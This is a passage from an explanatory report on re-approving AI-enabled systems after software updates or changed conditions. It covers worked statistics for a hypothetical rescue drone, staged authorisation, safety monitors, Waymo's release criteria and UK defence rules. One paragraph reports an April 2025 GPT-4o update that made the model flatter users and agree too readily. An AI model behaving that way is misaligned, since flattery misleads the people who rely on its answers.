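| UN vehicle approvals | The manufacturer notifies, then the authority judges | An extension or a new approval, with further tests if needed |

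The organisation that wants a change is usually the first to judge whether it is material. If it wrongly decides that the change is minor, the authority receives no application that could reveal the mistake. The authority could require the organisation to log every change it considers minor, with its reasons, and check a random sample.

### Many small changes

Suppose the rescue drone's developer releases ten updates in a year, and each lowers the detection rate by one percentage point, from 92% to 82% by the end. If the authority counts only drops of three points or more as material and compares each version with the one before, it will never reopen the approval. If it compares each version with the one it approved, it will reopen the approval at the third update.

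Comparing with the approved version also takes far fewer searches than testing each update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point drop from 92%, at the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 12,000 staged searches with each version. Detecting the full ten-point drop would take only about 175 with each. An authority without the resources to test every update properly can still test their combined effect once a year.

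The FDA takes this approach in its guidance, telling makers to compare a changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, so minor changes add up until together they require a submission. For a change control plan, the maker must also assess the combined effect of all planned changes. However, a new clearance resets the comparison, which allows the drift already described for chains of equivalent devices.

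DoDD 3000.09 also compares a modified weapon with what the officials approved, but it has no measure of difference for adding up the changes. The EU definition refers to "a change" that the original assessment did not foresee, so a provider might argue that none of its changes was substantial by itself. UN authorities could keep a running total from the notifications they receive. The counter-drone memorandum's rule depends on whether the configuration is still "the same", which is hard to judge after ten small updates.

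Overall accuracy can also stay constant while the system gets worse at something important. Suppose a quarter of missing people wear dark clothing. Over ten updates, the drone's detection rate for them falls from 90% to 72%, while its rate for everyone else rises from about 93% to 99%. The overall rate stays at 92%. A comparison with the approved version should therefore cover each important condition separately.

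Testers should also run the current version as a whole. A developer might test a new camera at the old flying height, later test the old camera at a greater height, and find no problem either time. The two changes could still cause a failure together, just as the M16's reliability depended on the combination of powder and buffer.

### An unchanged system in a changed world

Many counter-drone systems jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used drones that are guided through a fibre-optic cable and so have no radio link to jam. If attackers elsewhere switch to these drones, a jammer's old test results will no longer predict its success, even though the jammer itself hasn't changed.

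DoDD 3000.09 includes expected countermeasures among its triggers, but applies those triggers to "modified versions" of approved weapons. On a literal reading, a new countermeasure against an unmodified weapon doesn't require another senior review. The directive does require monitoring for changes in the environment, the data inputs and how units use the weapon, and more testing when such changes call for it. The counter-drone memorandum might treat a new type of drone as a material change, but the published summary doesn't make clear whether the change has to be in the system itself.

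The American and European product rules also apply mainly to changes somebody makes. They rely on monitoring and incident reports to detect changes in the world. California can act without a new application from a company. In October 2023, its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. The department considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Suspension can stop further harm, but it usually comes only after an incident has revealed the problem.

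Monitoring could give an earlier warning if someone is responsible for it. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report show* (2026). Ten of more than 300 projects are too few to estimate how common this is, and some were at an early stage. But an owner who hasn't planned to collect data on the conditions in which a system is used can't notice when those conditions change.

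An authority can sometimes calculate a trigger from the old tests. In the invented figures for the drone's aborted flights, the failure rate was 0.1% in clear air and 4% in fog. If the authority tolerates a 1% failure rate overall, the highest acceptable share of flights in fog is

(1% − 0.1%) / (4% − 0.1%) = about 23%

At the highest plausible failure rate in fog, 13.7%, the limit falls to under 7%. The approval could therefore require the owner to report back if more than 7% of flights in any season are in fog. More test flights in fog might justify a higher limit.

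Such a trigger works only for conditions that somebody thought to measure. To catch changes that nobody listed, the owner needs to keep measuring success, for example by staging a few searches each season. An expiry date would also force a review even if every monitored quantity looked normal.

### A new model under an old name

Companies often use AI models that run on the developer's computers, where the developer can change a model without changing its name and the customer may not notice. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its routine tests had not caught the problem, although some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. A firm that had approved GPT-4o for commenting on business plans would briefly have been using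 a version it had never tested.

Legal definitions of a model allocate duties, so a customer should not rely on them to decide whether old test results still apply. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything the same developer builds from one large initial training run as a single model. They generally treat another company that modifies the model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Developers can change a model's behaviour considerably with far less compute.

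UN Regulation 156 on software updates requires vehicle manufacturers to assess whether an update affects an approved system. It also provides for an identification number for the software relevant to an approval, which must change if an update requires the approval to be extended or replaced. The manufacturer still makes the initial assessment, but an inspector can read the number from the vehicle and compare it with the approval on file.

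MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, effective from September 2026, that requires teams to record the AI models, versions and important datasets they use to generate or test software. The guidance covers development tools rather than the models inside fielded systems, but an approval could require a similar record for those models.

For a hosted model, the record should include the version number, the developer's standing instructions to the model, the tools it can call and the filters on its output, since all of these can affect its behaviour. A buyer who holds the files can detect changes by calculating a digital fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly change if the files do. A buyer who can only send questions to the developer's computers can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of any change.

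That buyer can also run a set of fixed test cases every day. If an update changes 1% of answers, a set of 300 independent cases has a 95% chance of including at least one affected case, but if the update changes only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%. Many models' answers vary slightly even without an update, so the buyer first has to measure the normal day-to-day variation. An unusual shift is a good reason to ask the developer what has changed and to rerun the tests on which the approval depended, although it doesn't show that the model has become worse.

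## Limited and staged authorisation

An authority can permit a new use within limits instead of refusing it or approving it in full. It can then collect evidence and widen or withdraw the approval. For example, it might let a drone fly in one valley, for one winter, on at most 50 flights, or only with an operator who can take over.

A cap on the number of flights limits the total harm, whatever causes it. A limit on where the drone may fly keeps it in conditions that somebody has studied. Supervision makes each error less harmful, but the results then describe only supervised use. An end date means the owner must come back with evidence or let the permission lapse.

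Even a well-tested system may need limits, because its assessment may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini argue in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that risk estimates should include this doubt explicitly, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of how wrong an assessment can be. Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect with a hypothetical in which 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10% crash once in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of model they are on faces a crash risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight, almost all of it from the bad 10%.

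Safe operation can reduce this doubt quickly. If a model completes 500 flights without a crash, the risk on the next flight falls to about 1 in 135,000, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. But 500 flights would probably not reveal that a model crashes once in 10,000 flights.

### Fifty flights in falling snow

Suppose the mountain rescue service already has approval to fly over lying snow and now wants to fly while snow is falling. Snowflakes might confuse the sensor that keeps the drone away from cliffs. The engineers' pessimistic estimate is that this would cause a crash on 1% of flights. The authority will accept half a crash on average while it learns more, so the first stage can have

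0.5 tolerable crashes ÷ 0.01 crashes per flight = 50 flights

At the pessimistic rate, there is a 39% chance of at least one crash in those 50 flights. The authority can limit the harm further by ending the stage at the first crash. This works if the service flies one drone at a time, but a company that updates a thousand vehicles overnight could have several accidents before it hears about the first.

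If all 50 flights finish without a crash, the authority can conclude with 95% confidence only that the crash rate is below about 5.8%. That doesn't confirm the engineers' assumed rate of 1%, which determined the size of the stage. The flights are still strong evidence against a much higher rate, since a drone that crashed on one flight in ten would have only a 0.5% chance of completing all 50.

The same happens with any pessimistic failure rate, because ruling it out takes about as many clean trials as would produce three failures at that rate. A stage that tolerates fewer than three expected losses at that rate is therefore too short to rule it out. The service could fly the 300 or so flights it needs if it used cheap drones over an empty slope, where three crashes might be acceptable. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly recommends that the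 Pentagon adapt its test-safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life.

If the authority relied on the flight record alone, it would have to widen the approval very slowly. The crash rate could be as high as 5.8%, so a limit of half an expected crash per stage would allow only eight more flights. Each later stage could include about a sixth as many flights as had already been completed without a crash, and the service would need about a dozen further stages to reach 300 flights.

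An authority that widens the authorisation faster is relying on other evidence and should state which. The drone's logs could be a good source of such evidence. If the sensor often reported obstacles that weren't there, and the drone swerved towards real ones, the service was lucky to avoid a crash. If the sensor worked normally even in heavy snow, the engineers have a reason to lower their estimate of the risk. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a separate failure probability for each operating situation, which assessors update as evidence comes in. An authority with such a record could lift the cap for light snow and keep it for heavy snow.

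### Confidence from past safe operation

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how quickly an owner can extend the use of a system that has had no accidents. They calculated the probability that the system will complete a given amount of further use without an accident, rather than estimating its failure rate. The confidence horizon is the amount of further use for which this probability stays above a chosen level, such as 95%.

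In its simplest form, the method needs one judgement, *P*, which is the assessor's confidence before any flights that the system has no fault that could cause the mishap. If it has no such fault, it never fails in this way. If it has one, it fails with an unknown probability *q* on each flight. After a clean record, the chance that the future flights will also be clean is

[P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(past + future flights)] ÷ [P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^(past flights)]

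Nobody knows *q*, so the assessor uses the value that makes this chance lowest. That value lies between the extremes, because a fault that often caused crashes would have shown up already, and one that hardly ever caused them would matter little.

For example, suppose an assessor is 92% confident that falling snow can't make a drone crash, and the drone has completed 50 flights without a crash. The worst case for the next 250 flights is a fault that causes a crash about once in 140 flights. A drone with that fault would have had a 70% chance of completing the first 50 flights, so the record raises the assessor's confidence only from 92% to about 94%. The chance of another 250 flights without a crash is then about 95%, so the horizon is five times the length of the record.

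The horizon depends heavily on the assessor's starting confidence. The table uses the multiples that Bishop and colleagues calculated for 95% confidence.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no fault | Horizon as a multiple of the clean record | Further flights after 50 clean ones |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 10 |
| 82% | 1 | 50 |
| 88% | 2 | 100 |
| 92% | 5 | 250 |

An assessor who starts at 92% believes, before the first flight, that the drone has at least a 92% chance of never crashing in this way. Permission for the next 250 flights is based mostly on that belief, so an authority should examine the reasons for it at least as carefully as the flight record.

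The horizon also shortens in calendar time if the fleet grows, because a larger fleet uses up the permitted operation faster. With a multiple of five, one year of safe operation supports five more years if the fleet stays constant, but only about 17 months if new vehicles enter service at a steady rate. In one of the paper's examples, an operator runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, and the horizon drops to about ten months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

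The method best suits simple machines in controlled places, such as self-driving metro trains, which an assessor might reasonably believe have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues don't expect assessors to have much confidence that a car for public roads has no such faults. They suggest starting instead from a belief that the car's failure rate is very low, which supports predictions only for a short early period. The method would also be useless for the drone's failures to detect people, because the drone already misses 8% of them in woodland.

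A single mishap removes all the confidence the method has built up. The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its conditions change, but *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work that can also use evidence from before a change.

### Monitors for the approved conditions

Limits on conditions only work if someone or something notices when the system is operating outside them. A crew can check some limits before take-off, but the weather can change during a flight. The drone therefore needs a monitor, which is a device or program that detects when conditions are outside the limits and triggers a response, such as a warning or a return to base.

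Some monitors measure a listed condition directly, for instance with a thermometer or by comparing the drone's position with a map. Others check for unfamiliar inputs, such as images that differ greatly from the training photographs. This second kind can react to conditions nobody listed, but its alarms are harder to interpret because an unusual image may not be difficult for the drone. It can also miss difficult images that look ordinary.

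A monitor needs its own evidence, which may not transfer either. Suppose the developer tested a snow monitor in a valley with large, wet flakes. It detected 95% of snowfalls and gave a false alarm on 5% of dry flights. Nobody knows how well it will detect fine, dry snow on a high ridge. Even if both rates stay the same, where snow falls on 2% of flights only 28% of alarms will be real, and the crew may start to ignore them. Evidence for a thermometer transfers more easily, because engineers understand what affects its readings.

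A monitor may also perform differently when it protects a different system. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it protects. For example, a monitor might catch 99% of a car's dangerous manoeuvres because most of them involve late braking, which it detects well. If a software update fixes the late braking, the monitor may miss most of the remaining dangerous manoeuvres. Its catch rate would then fall even though the car had improved.

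Testers have to check how the drone responds to an alarm as well as the alarm itself. If snow starts during a search and the drone turns back, it has to fly home through the snow it was supposed to avoid. An authority should therefore ask for some test flights beyond the approved limit, even if it doesn't intend to move that limit.

### Waymo's criteria for a new release

Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the driverless car industry had no consensus on how companies should determine that they are ready to deploy. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe the twelve criteria that the company uses when it reviews a new release:

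| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards, including foreseeable misuse, and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model of good driving |
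| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and expected rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
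| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each reported software bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | New risks that appear while the cars are in service |

Each method has a specialist who is responsible for it and reports its results. A committee of senior leaders then recommends a decision, and a Safety Board makes it. No criterion has formal priority over the others. Some of the evidence comes from earlier releases. Waymo considers this evidence still relevant to the new release's behaviour, but the paper doesn't specify how the company decides this.

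The board also decides how the company may use the release. It has four main controls:

- which new conditions to include, such as denser fog
- how quickly the release spreads through the fleet and in each city
- how many miles the whole fleet may drive
- how to divide those miles between cities

Limiting each city's mileage lets Waymo allow for differences that a list of permitted conditions leaves out, such as how much rain falls within the permitted range. After the release, staff check whether the cars perform as the review predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this step.

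An outsider can't use the twelve criteria to check a decision, because Favarò and colleagues deliberately publish no numerical targets. They also don't say how many miles a typical first stage allows. Waymo's own staff set the targets, judge the results and approve the release, and the overall assessment of risk is qualitative. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked an entire deployment and restricted an active one, so the process can stop a release, but they don't say how often this has happened. Waymo's school bus recall in December 2025 is a reason for caution, because the software on the road that autumn had presumably passed the review of road rules.

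### Limits and withdrawal in UK defence

The UK armed forces must follow the Ministry of Defence directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), better known as JSP 936. If staff demonstrate an AI system's performance on anything other than the final operational system, the directive requires them to analyse, understand and mitigate the differences. They must do the same when they move AI between operational systems with different computers or inputs. If they buy a civilian robot, they must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and test whether its performance drops.

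Staff must also define the approved operational design domain, which in JSP 936 means the environment where the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. They must constrain the AI's behaviour, for instance by place, time or function, and show that it behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside the domain. During use, they must monitor both the surroundings and the AI's performance. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, they must withdraw it until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. They must not adopt AI for applications where the difficulty of assurance presents too much risk.

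MOD sets the level of approval according to residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. The most serious cases go to the top of the ministry, and exceptionally to ministers, while the organisation running the project can approve minor ones. A unit that accepts tight limits may therefore need only lower-level approval. This seems reasonable for a first stage, but the rating depends on the limits and monitors working, and they may not have been tested in the new setting. MOD requires a new ethical risk assessment when material changes in scope suggest that the overall risk has changed, so substantially widening the scope should send the decision back for review.

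JSP 936 requires staff to monitor performance at an "appropriate rate", which each team has to interpret. It doesn't prescribe stages, sample sizes or failure rates. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use, so a team that monitors closely only in the first weeks might miss the failure. The directive's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

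MOD's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, updated in January 2026, moves closer to continuous testing than earlier guidance. It says that assurance increasingly doesn't need to be a separate gateway that a system passes before use. The ministry wants to combine simulation and test ranges with data from exercises and operations, which could supply the evidence that a staged approval needs. But without a gateway, someone still has to decide when the evidence justifies wider use, or use may expand without anyone deciding that it should.

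### The cost of delay

In the same guidance, the ministry also argues for speed. It says its current approach to testing can't keep up with how fast it needs to develop equipment and learn from the battlefield. Some systems may need updates within minutes or hours, and opponents will accept greater safety and ethical risks in their own tests. Brigadier Chris Coton, who leads work on future concepts, writes that testing "must drive, not delay, technical evolution". On this view, refusing a new system is not a safe default, because soldiers must keep using the old one and the threat may have changed by the time testing ends.

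A calculation can show when this argument works. Suppose the drone would save one life in every 50 searches in falling snow, and the rescue service has ten such searches a month. Another six months of testing would lead to an average of 1.2 more deaths. If 1% of flights crashed, and one crash in 100 killed somebody on the ground, the 60 flights in that period would cause an average of 0.006 deaths. Waiting would therefore lead to 200 times as many deaths as it prevented.

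The benefit is the least certain figure here, because nobody has measured how many people the drone finds in falling snow. If it finds few, and the ground teams skip the areas it has covered, more people could die. Both the benefit and the danger depend on how the system performs in the new use, though people who argue for speed may treat only the danger as uncertain. If the service flew the drone alongside the usual ground search, it would gain some of the benefit immediately and find out how large that benefit is.

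Fast authorisation is easier to justify when the current alternative is clearly bad and the authority can stop the new use quickly. It is harder to justify when a few weeks of testing could settle the main doubt, or when a failure would do permanent harm.

### Who bears the risk and who ends the trial

Early use may benefit some people and endanger others. The Patriot batteries in Iraq protected troops and bases from missiles, but their errors killed allied aircrew. A pedestrian near a driverless car hasn't agreed to take part in a trial, and a soldier may be unable to refuse. An authority can't ask everyone on a road for consent, but it can require public notice and compensation for injuries. It can also reject a trial that puts one community at risk for another's benefit.

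Temporary approvals may also be hard to end. By the end of the first stage, the owner has bought equipment and trained staff, and may have given up the old method. The official in charge may then find it easier to extend the approval than to withdraw it. The US counter-drone memorandum could add to the pressure to extend, because it requires a written explanation for refusing a request.

There is little public evidence on how often authorities withdraw staged approvals of AI. Waymo gives no counts, and California's suspension of Cruise's driverless permits is a single case. Drug regulation has a longer record. The FDA can grant accelerated approval to a drug on early evidence, usually on condition that its maker runs further trials to confirm that patients benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Scheffer Cliff (2024) examined 46 such approvals for cancer drugs, granted between 2013 and 2017:

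| Status after more than five years | Share of the 46 approvals |
|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 22% |
| Still undecided | 15% |

Only 43% of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. Withdrawal is therefore a real possibility, but a drug can also stay on the market for years without the expected evidence. Drugs differ from AI systems in many ways, especially since a developer may change its software several times in five years. An authority can still reduce the same danger with AI systems by writing down the conditions for withdrawal before the trial starts and letting the permission expire unless someone renews it.

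Even a well-designed stage produces little evidence if users don't report failures. If crews reported only half of their failures, 50 apparently clean flights would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 11.6%, twice the earlier limit. Crews may also know that they could lose the drone if they report a failure. MOD proposes combining data from onboard systems with objective evidence from testers in the field, which would reduce the reliance on voluntary reports. A log will record a crash but not a person the drone missed, so the trial still needs some staged searches.
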